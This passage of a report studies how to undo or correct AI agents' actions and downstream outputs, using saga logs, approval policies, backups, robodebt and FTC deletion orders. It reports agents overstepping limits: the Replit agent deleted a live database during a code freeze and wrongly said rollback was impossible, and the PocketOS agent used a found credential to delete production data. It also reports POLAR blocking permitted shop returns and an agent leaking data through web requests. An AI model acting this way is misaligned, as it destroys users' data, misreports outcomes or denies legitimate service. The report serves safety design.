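The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count deliberately sending content to an outsider as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the stored message. A correction may repair most of the harm if the email gave the wrong date, but it can't undo the disclosure of somebody's medical history. A program that can't tell these cases apart should treat sent emails as irreversible.

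An agent can also disclose information while appearing only to read. For example, it could put a claimant's details into the address of a web page it requests, which would send them to the page's owner. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires asking a person before any such request once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. They could identify the action responsible in 29 successful attacks, and the rule would have triggered a question about all 29. A simpler rule that required asking only before changes would have covered 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the stricter rule would have triggered 1,904 questions, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. The recordings can't show how people would have answered.

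### Recording each action and its remedy

The standard method for undoing a series of actions is the *saga*, which comes from databases. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, who introduced it in 1987. Databases normally treat a group of changes as one transaction, so that either all of them happen or none do. This works badly for long tasks because it can hold up everyone else's work. A saga splits the task into small transactions and gives each one a compensating action.

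For an agent, the method has four steps:

1. A separate program writes each action in a log before the agent carries it out, and marks it "pending".
2. When the action succeeds, the program records the result, including any reference number that an undo would need.
3. The program pairs the action with a compensating one, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight".
4. If the task fails, the program works backwards through the log and compensates for each completed action.

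If somebody halts the agent while an action is still pending, staff have to check whether it happened before they undo it.

### A rollback that erases a colleague's work

Suppose a hotel guest asks to move her stay because of a hospital appointment. The hotel's agent confuses her with another guest of the same name and changes the wrong booking. It takes six actions before anyone notices:

| Action | Undo | What may remain |
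|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the booking | None needed | Nothing |
| 2. Moves the stay from 10 May to 17 May | Move it back | Somebody else may have booked the room |
| 3. Charges the guest's card $80 | Refund it | The guest may be short of money for a few days |
| 4. Saves the receipt in a private folder | Delete it | Nothing |
| 5. Emails the guest about the move and the hospital appointment | Send a correction | The guest knows about somebody else's appointment |
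| 6. Changes the date in a shared guest record | Put the old date back | Colleagues may have acted on the wrong date |

Undoing actions in reverse order matters because later actions can depend on earlier ones. The hotel's payment system attaches the $80 to the booking for 17 May. If the program moved the booking first, it might no longer find the charge it has to refund. The algorithm that Zhai and colleagues published starts with the earliest action that conflicts with the user's wishes and works forwards, so it could fail here.

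The correction email is an exception to the reverse order, and the program should send it last. If the program worked strictly backwards, it would tell the guest that her stay was back on 10 May before finding out whether the room was still free.

Restoring a shared record can also erase other people's changes. After the agent changed the date, a receptionist added that the guest has a severe nut allergy. If the program restores the copy it saved before the agent's change, the date will be correct but the allergy note will be gone. An automatic comparison would find nothing wrong, because the record will match its earlier state exactly. The program should therefore restore only the date. If the receptionist has changed the date as well, a person has to decide which one is right.

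Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this failure with real tools. In all eight trials where a colleague edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. A program that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another test, an agent and then a colleague each saved a change to a project's history, and the usual undo command removed the colleague's entry instead of the agent's. The researchers chose these cases to expose failures, so the tests don't show how common such failures are in ordinary work.

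*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface that marks other people's edits as conflicts for the user to settle. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two ordinary agents did so in none of their 8 trials because they had no restore function. Across the whole benchmark, TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the simpler of those agents.

### Undoing afterwards or refusing beforehand

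Two recent systems, STRATUS and RAC, undo actions after something goes wrong, while a third, POLAR, refuses actions it doesn't know how to undo.

STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *POLAR* that it works in short batches and keeps a list of its actions. If a batch, such as a restart and a changed setting, raises a score that measures how severe the fault is, an "undo agent" reverses the whole batch. This method suits servers, whose condition a program can measure within minutes, but it would probably miss harm that the score doesn't measure, such as a lost allergy note. According to the survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the evidence for rollback and related safeguards in agents comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

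RAC uses a saga. When an action fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do it. If both attempts fail, RAC reverses everything and tells the agent what happened. Perera and colleagues tested RAC on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs, compared with 45% to 90% for a plain agent. A run could count as a success if the agent handed the customer to a person without leaving unwanted changes behind.

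The researchers also added three planning tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. They ran each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared RAC with SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task in advance. SagaLLM's published code didn't run properly, so they used their own repaired version.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
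| A machine fails temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RAC did worst on the flight task, which is the closest to undoing an agent's completed work. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, it failed all three runs of that task. Three runs are too few to show that the stronger model is worse at this, but they don't support the idea that better models will solve the problem. Another weakness is that RAC's published procedure reports the error and stops if one compensating action fails. If the hotel refund failed, the stay would remain on 17 May.

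POLAR checks for a way back before the agent acts. People first write down which tools can undo which others, and give each undo step a score between 0 and 1:

*score of an undo step = confidence that it works × (1 − share lost)*

Suppose a cancellation is given a 95% confidence of working, and its fee counts as a 10% loss. The step then scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A series of undo steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the agent's action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no way to undo the action.

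Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the same three kinds of customer service. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service, including four of the six for the airline. For the shop, scores fell with five of the six models. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there that the customers may have wanted.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo changes. In a further test with one model, the full version of POLAR raised the airline score by 0.080. A version that treated every change as impossible to undo, and so refused nearly all of them, raised it by 0.087. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of their method from the benefit of refusing more often. Their scores also measure whether the agent completed the task correctly, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

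### When the program knows no remedy

RAC can compensate for an action only if it can find a remedy. It looks first in what developers have declared about the tool, and if there is no remedy there, it asks a language model to find one. If that fails too, RAC assumes that the tool has no side effects.

RAC treats an action as harmless if it finds no remedy for it. That is right for reading a file but wrong for the most dangerous actions, because irreversible actions have no remedy. If RAC found no remedy for the hotel's email, the guest might never get a correction.

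Perera and colleagues call the default a simplification and give two reasons for it. First, many harmless tools, such as a command that prints text, have no opposite, and raising an error each time would interrupt ordinary work. Second, no compensation system can help with an action that has side effects but no remedy. That may be true of the software, but a receptionist can still phone the guest if the program reports that it couldn't undo the email.

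Waghmare and Sufi treat an unknown action as irreversible, whereas RAC treats an action as harmless if it finds no remedy for it. Waghmare and Sufi's list of 536 tools allows a rough comparison of the two defaults. They label 333 tools as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. If RAC found no remedy for any of these 448 tools, it would treat them all as harmless and be wrong about roughly a quarter. Under the stricter default, an agent would have to ask people about the 333 harmless tools until somebody labelled them.

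However, labelling takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the list, and most of the others put the tool in a class whose actions are harder to undo. An organisation could start with the tools its own agents use, label the ones that only read, and have the program ask for approval before running anything unlabelled.

### Backups the agent can't reach

If an agent deletes data, a compensating action can't restore it unless a copy survives. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, who runs the business community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and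 rollback. A user in Lemkin's position should therefore check with the provider before believing an agent that says data is gone.

The Stack reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore. Replit then began separating the databases developers experiment on from the ones their customers use. Where it works, separation is better than a backup, because an agent can't delete a database it can't access.

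Cleaning up a mistake can do more damage than the mistake itself, as Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for online courses, found in February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes what happened. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment according to a file listing what already exists. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing equipment and began building duplicates. Grigorev cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some of the duplicates.

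Grigorev stopped the agent's first command in time to prevent serious harm. He then asked the agent to remove what the command had created and gave it the old computer's files for comparison. The agent loaded an old list from those files, which described the real course platform, and told Terraform to destroy everything on it. Grigorev hadn't checked the list of what would be deleted, and he lost two and a half years of students' work along with the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

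Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night a program tests the latest backup by building a new database from it and running a simple query. Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him.

Two months later, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides booking software to car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. The agent's written rules forbade destructive commands that nobody had asked for, but the key allowed the deletion, and the hosting company, Railway, didn't ask for confirmation.

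The usual backups were on the same volume as the database, so PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. Customers who had joined since that copy was made were missing from the restored database, but the payment company was still billing them. Railway later recovered the data. Its account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, mentions disaster backups kept at another site but doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

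In both 2026 cases, the agent could delete the customer's ordinary backups with the same access it used to delete the data. At least one backup should therefore need credentials that the agent can't find or use. That backup must also be recent. If the benefits office lost its database and had only a three-month-old copy, it would lose about 54,000 decisions. A copy from the previous night would limit the loss to 600.

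### When to ask a person, and when to wait

An overseer who checks every action will soon approve almost everything, so the office has to choose which actions the agent should ask about. Suppose one action in 100 is wrong, a clerk catches half of the wrong ones, and each question takes three minutes. The clerk has to spend ten hours answering 200 questions to prevent one mistake. Asking is worthwhile only if the mistake would do more harm than losing ten hours of the clerk's work. If the clerk caught only 13.6% of the wrong actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, preventing one mistake would take about 37 hours.

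A wrong entry that staff can correct in a minute doesn't justify that effort, but passing a false debt to a collection agency may well. The office should therefore let the agent make changes that it can undo exactly, keep a log of them, and ask a person before any irreversible action. Waghmare and Sufi recommend roughly the same policy. For compensable actions, they suggest either asking a person or setting a budget in advance.

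Even this policy can lead to many questions, because the software asks before compensable actions as well as those that are harder to undo. Of the 770 successful recorded runs without an attack, only 119 would have finished without a question. Setting a budget in advance for small refunds and similar actions would reduce the number of questions.

If an action is delayed, the agent may not need to ask a person for approval first, because the action can still be cancelled. For example, a clerk can delete an email waiting in an outbox before anyone reads it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway announced in May 2026 that it had begun keeping volumes for 48 hours after they are deleted through its API. Replit keeps deleted databases for seven days (Palmer, 2025). The agent must not be able to shorten the delay itself.

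A delay helps only if somebody discovers the mistake before the delay ends. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough. Wrong refusals at the benefits office are much harder to spot. The office could hold every refusal until the weekly audit, but by its own estimate of how much waiting harms claimants, a week's hold would do more harm than the faulty update. Debts already wait up to a month before the office passes them to the collection agency, so a clerk could check them during that time without making any claimant wait longer for money.

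## Correcting outputs that others have already used

The benefits office can cancel a false debt in its own records within a minute. But if the debt has already gone to the collection agency, the agency may have written to the claimant, added a fee and reported the debt to a credit-reference company, and cancelling the office's entry doesn't reverse any of those steps. Within one workflow, a log and a list of compensating actions may be enough to undo a mistake. Once other organisations have relied on an output, somebody also has to find them and get them to act.

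### Time to intercept and time for harm to build up

Two delays determine how much there is to correct. The first is the time between an output and its first effect, when staff can still intercept the output. Harm then builds up during the second, which lasts from that effect until the first evidence that something is wrong.

At the benefits office, the first delay lasts only until the next morning, when the refusal letter goes out, but the second lasts about 30 days, until the appeal arrives. Suppose staff discover the faulty update on the evening of day 30, two days after the latest weekly payment file, when the update has added 540 wrongful refusals. Staff can hold back that day's 18 letters and put 36 people back into the next payment file. The other 504 have already had a refusal letter and missed a payment. Holding every letter for an extra week wouldn't spare them if the office still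 relied on appeals to reveal the fault, because the appeals would also come a week later.

### Following one refusal

Suppose the faulty update reviews the claim of a woman who has received benefits for months. It wrongly decides that she wasn't entitled to the last three payments and stops future ones. A month later, that decision appears in five places, and each needs a different correction.

| Where the refusal has gone | What it has become | What a correction must do |
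|---|---|---|
| The office's database | A refused claim | Withdraw the decision, reopen the claim and keep the old entry for investigators |
| The letter | A document that her landlord may have read | Send a new letter that identifies the first by date and withdraws it |
| The payment file | A missing line | Pay the arrears now instead of waiting for next week's file |
| The debt record | An overpayment of three payments | Cancel the debt and return any money already deducted |
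| The collection agency | A case with its own number, letters and fees | Close the case, refund what she paid and withdraw any report to a credit-reference company |

A clerk who reopens the claim has completed only the first row. The debt software may run only when the office makes a decision, so withdrawing the decision may not cancel the debt. The office should contact the agency first, because the agency will keep writing to her until someone tells it to stop. She also needs written proof that the debt was false, in case an old copy turns up later.

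### Why corrections get lost

Suppose the refusal passes from the office's decision team to its debt team, then to the collection agency, a credit-reference company, a company that screens tenants and finally a landlord. A correction has to make the same five handovers. If each one passes it on with probability 0.9, then:

*chance that the correction reaches the landlord = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59*

With ten handovers, the chance falls to 35%.

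This calculation assumes that the handovers are independent, so a correction that has passed four of them still has a 90% chance at the fifth. Real failures may cluster. For example, if 10% of corrections lack a reference number and all of those fail at the first handover, while the rest always get through, 90% would reach the landlord. The result could also be worse than 59%, for example if each company shortens the message before passing it on, so that the next one has less information.

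Errors often spread more reliably than corrections. The refusal moves through automatic file transfers, while the correction may depend on somebody reading an email. If each transfer works 99% of the time, about 95 of 100 wrong refusals would reach the end of this chain, and about 39 of those would stay uncorrected.

### Users nobody knows about

The office could avoid the chain by writing to the landlord directly, but it may not know that the landlord has seen the refusal. Software teams have a similar problem when another team uses their outputs without telling them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls such users *undeclared consumers*. For example, another department might copy the benefits office's list of refusals into a program that predicts fraud, and the copy would stay wrong after the office corrected its own list.

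The same paper describes *correction cascades*, in which one team builds a model that adjusts another model's output for a slightly different purpose, and other teams may then adjust the result. Suppose the office's system gives each claim a risk score, and the faulty update scores self-employed people 10 points too high. The housing department notices and subtracts 10 points from their scores before using them. When the office restores the old version, its scores are right again, but housing still subtracts 10 points and now underestimates the risk, as does any team that relies on housing's figures.

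Rolling back a model can therefore create new errors for people who had adapted to the errors of the withdrawn version. If there is time, the office can announce the change and let users compare both versions' scores. In an emergency, it has to restore the earlier version first, then warn the users it knows about on the same day.

Responsibility for the correction is also divided. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that several organisations linked by data flows jointly produce many outcomes. Tomašev and colleagues expect this "problem of many hands" to make accountability hard to trace in large groups of AI agents.

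In the case of the woman with the false debt, the supplier knows which version of the system decided her claim, the office knows whom it refused, and the agency knows whom it told about the debt. None of them can trace the whole error alone, and each can blame another. If the agency earns a commission on what it collects, it also has a reason to respond slowly. The office should coordinate the correction because it chose both companies and is the only one she applied to. Its contracts should specify which records each company must keep, how quickly it must pass on a correction, and who pays.

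### When agents copy each other's mistakes

AI agents can make these handovers in seconds, and many keep notes that they or other agents read later. Suppose one of the office's agents misreads a payslip and notes that a claimant hid some income. A second agent includes the note in a summary, and a third relies on the summary to refuse a claim.

Whether the error dies out depends on how many new false records each false record produces. If the average is 1.5, a single bad note leads to about 58 new records in the tenth round of copying, and 171 in total. Checks that catch just 47% of the new false records would bring the average down to 0.8, and the total would never rise much above five. This calculation is rough because the spread would slow once most of the agents had read the note.

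An agent may also treat a claim as well established because it appears in three places, even if all three copies come from one misread payslip. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, lists "corroboration laundering" among the failures it covers. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a person verify agents' outputs before they affect real-world systems. That could stop the refusal, but the false note would remain for the next agent to read.

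Deleting the note is only part of the repair. Ding and colleagues point out that summaries and search indexes made from a record can remain after the record is deleted. Some systems "forget" a record only by lowering its priority, so the right query can still retrieve it.

The office also has to find the decisions that relied on the note. It can do this if every action carries a reference to the records that justified it, a property Ding and colleagues call *rollback traceability*. The software has to save that reference when the agent acts, because a later search of the agent's memory shows what it contains at that point, not what the agent used when it acted.

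Suppose the false note affected 40 of the 54,000 decisions the office made in three months. If the software saved the references, staff can find those 40 and redo them in about 13 hours. Otherwise, they would have to redo all 54,000 to be sure of finding the 40, which would take 18,000 hours. In practice, the search would probably return more than 40 decisions, since an agent may cite a note that made no difference to the result.

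Few researchers have worked on this kind of repair. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving records and only 27 with any form of rollback. Those 27 cover three different abilities: restoring the agent's memory, reversing a half-finished task, and, most rarely, undoing effects in the outside world. Of the works the survey groups under multi-agent systems, 18 deal with writing records and none with rollback. The survey describes its collection as a map of the field, not a complete count, but a few missed papers are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

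Ding and colleagues note that two common tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent's action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

### Robodebt

In Australia's robodebt scheme, the government kept acting on automated errors after people had pointed them out. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits.

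Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when he claims benefits. He correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging his income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight he claimed. If someone in his position didn't explain the difference, the government recorded a debt.

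According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. It took some of the money from people's later benefits and tax refunds. It also used private debt collectors, as the Federal Court of Australia recorded when it approved an earlier settlement in 2021. Most of the dates below come from these two judgments.

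| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging may not be consistent with the law |
| February 2015 | Officials tell two ministers that the plan would need new legislation |
| March 2015 | Officials prepare a Cabinet proposal that doesn't mention averaging and describes new legislation as unnecessary |
| About July 2015 | The scheme begins |
| By 30 May 2017 | A tribunal has rejected averaging in about 29 decisions |
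| November 2019 | The government consents to a court declaration that a debt in a test case is invalid, and the scheme ends |
| November 2020 | The parties sign a settlement, by which point the government has refunded A$707.9 million |
| June 2021 | The court approves the settlement, which adds A$112 million |
| July 2023 | A Royal Commission, a public inquiry, publishes its report |
| June 2026 | The court approves up to A$548.5 million more |
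| July 2028 | Expected date of the last individual payments |

The first warning about the scheme arose in the social services department while another department was designing it, before there were any debts. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the inquiry found no evidence that the social services department passed on its advice at the time. A version of the warning reached ministers in February 2015, but it was missing from the Cabinet proposal a few weeks later. The warning was lost within government before any claimant was involved, which shows that warnings, like corrections, can get lost at handovers.

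The tribunal decisions gave the government a second chance to correct the scheme. Each one decided one person's case, but the government neither changed the scheme nor appealed so that a court could settle the question. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. The commission recommended that both departments set up systems to alert senior officials to significant tribunal decisions.

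The government had refunded about 94% of the recovered money by the time of the first settlement. Compensation for other losses has taken much longer, partly because important records came to light late. In 2021 the court saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The inquiry then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. The parties settled before that claim went to trial.

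The second settlement also required people to register before they could claim. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, although the court later accepted registrations up to 15 May. About 116,000 people registered, at most about 27% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Some of those who didn't register may have decided that a small payment wasn't worth the effort. One objector noted that the first settlement had required no registration and warned that vulnerable people might not realise they now had to act.

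Late correction is also expensive. The current estimate for administering the second settlement is A$56.9 million, or about A$490 for each person who registered. The fixed payments are A$1,750 for most people who lost money and A$1,000 for others who can show that the false debt harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment.

Compensation could not repair all the harm. People told the court in 2021 about financial hardship, anxiety and the shame of the government treating them as welfare cheats. A mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt she says he didn't owe. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to robodebt. The second settlement compensates people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death, but Beach calls the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing" and writes that no sum could be adequate.

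### Deleting a model that learned from the wrong data

An output can also affect other models trained on it. If a department trains a fraud model on the benefits office's wrong refusals, correcting the refusals afterwards won't change what the model has learned. Regulators have dealt with a similar problem when companies trained models on improperly collected data.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, alleged that it had switched on face recognition for most mobile users without asking them, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to an order with three deadlines, set out in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*:

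- It had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts.
- It had 90 days to delete *face embeddings*, numerical descriptions of users' faces, unless the user had agreed to them.
- It also had 90 days to delete any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data.

Checking the third step is hard. The company had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement and report on its compliance after a year. In January 2022 it reported, under its new name Paravision, that it had deleted the models. The evidence for this is the company's own statement, though Mintz (2024), a law firm, considers it proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The risk of prosecution for perjury is a strong reason to be truthful, but an honest company can still overlook a copy on an old server.

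The FTC can also demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer. An inspector could use these powers to confirm that a known file has been deleted, but not to rule out other copies. Testing the company's current model wouldn't rule them out either, because a new model trained on lawful photos might perform just as well as the old one.

The order also doesn't cover decisions that people had already made with the deleted models. Some later orders extend further downstream. When the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition, it required the company to ask third parties that had received the data to delete it too. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, who advise companies on such orders, point out that many models use other models' outputs as inputs, so a deletion order may require destroying several linked models.

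Requiring companies to delete their models can go too far. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must destroy a model even if the unlawful data made up a tiny part of its training and added nothing to its value. He notes that no court had yet ruled on the remedy, and recommends that courts consider how culpable the company was, who would be harmed by the deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

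A narrower remedy would probably work for the fraud model. Suppose the department trained it on 500,000 decisions, including 900 wrong refusals from the faulty period. The department could correct those 900, retrain the model, and check which past fraud decisions change. It can do this only if it kept the training data and can identify the 900 refusals.

### Preparing before an output leaves

A *holding period* is least disruptive where the output has to wait anyway, as debts do before the monthly transfer. If 200 of a month's refusals create debts, clerks would need about 67 hours to check them all. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended another kind of hold, in which staff should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it or the agency is reviewing it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. However, some people who owe money will dispute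 the debt to gain time.

A *version label* on every letter, payment and debt record shows which version of the system produced it. Labels take little work to add, but they only show which decisions might be wrong, so clerks must still recheck those decisions to find the errors. In 30 days the faulty update refuses 4,140 claims, 900 of them wrongly, and clerks would need about 1,380 hours to decide all 4,140 again. Without labels, an office that had been running both versions side by side would have to recheck the old version's refusals as well. The office should also test whether the label is still there after each handover, because a bank's or an agency's software may discard a field it doesn't recognise.

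To contact the people who hold those outputs, the office needs a *register of recipients*. It can give every user a separate key, so that its software records who takes each copy. The office's register won't include copies that recipients pass on, so each recipient needs to keep a register too. These registers create a privacy risk, because they show which organisations know that a person has claimed benefits.

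*Expiry dates* help with copies that nobody has registered. The collection agency could be required to confirm each debt with the office every month and stop collecting any debt the office doesn't confirm. A cancelled debt would then drop off the agency's list within a month, even if the correction got lost. A fault in the renewal system would also halt legitimate work, as it would with an agent's expiring permissions. Expiry dates also have no effect if the recipient's software ignores them.

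An expiry date can also remove a protection. Australia's benefits agency could mark the files of vulnerable people, and the Royal Commission recommended that these markers no longer expire automatically. Staff should contact the person before removing one. The benefits office should therefore let debts and refusals expire unless somebody renews them, but keep protective markers and records of corrections until a person decides to remove them. The Royal Commission also recommended restoring a six-year limit on legal action to recover benefit debts, which would work as a final expiry date.

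### Calling outputs back

A *recall notice* should require the recipient to confirm the correction. If the first notice works 90% of the time and the office sends a second whenever it gets no confirmation, the success rate rises to 99%, provided the two attempts fail independently. If every organisation in the five-step chain did the same, the chance of a correction reaching the landlord would rise from 59% to 95%. But for 900 wrong refusals with five recipients each, the office and its partners would have to send 4,500 notices and chase about 450 of them.

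Only organisations, not claimants, should have to reply to these notices. Robodebt raised debts against people who failed to explain a difference, and its second settlement paid only people who registered. The benefits office already has its claimants' bank details, so it can pay the arrears without asking anyone to apply. Claimants would need to apply only for losses the office has no record of, such as a late-rent fee.

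An error may remain even after a recipient confirms the correction. The office can check by auditing a random sample of 100 claimants whose records were corrected. With their permission, it would find out whether the arrears reached their accounts and whether the agency or the credit-reference company still lists a debt. At half an hour each, the audit would take 50 hours. If all 100 are clear, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all claimants with corrected records still have a problem. If ten still have a debt on record, about 90 of the 900 probably do, and staff need to trace where those corrections stopped.

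Auditors should also ask the claimants whether anyone else has turned them down because of the refusal. They may know of a landlord or lender who is not on any register.
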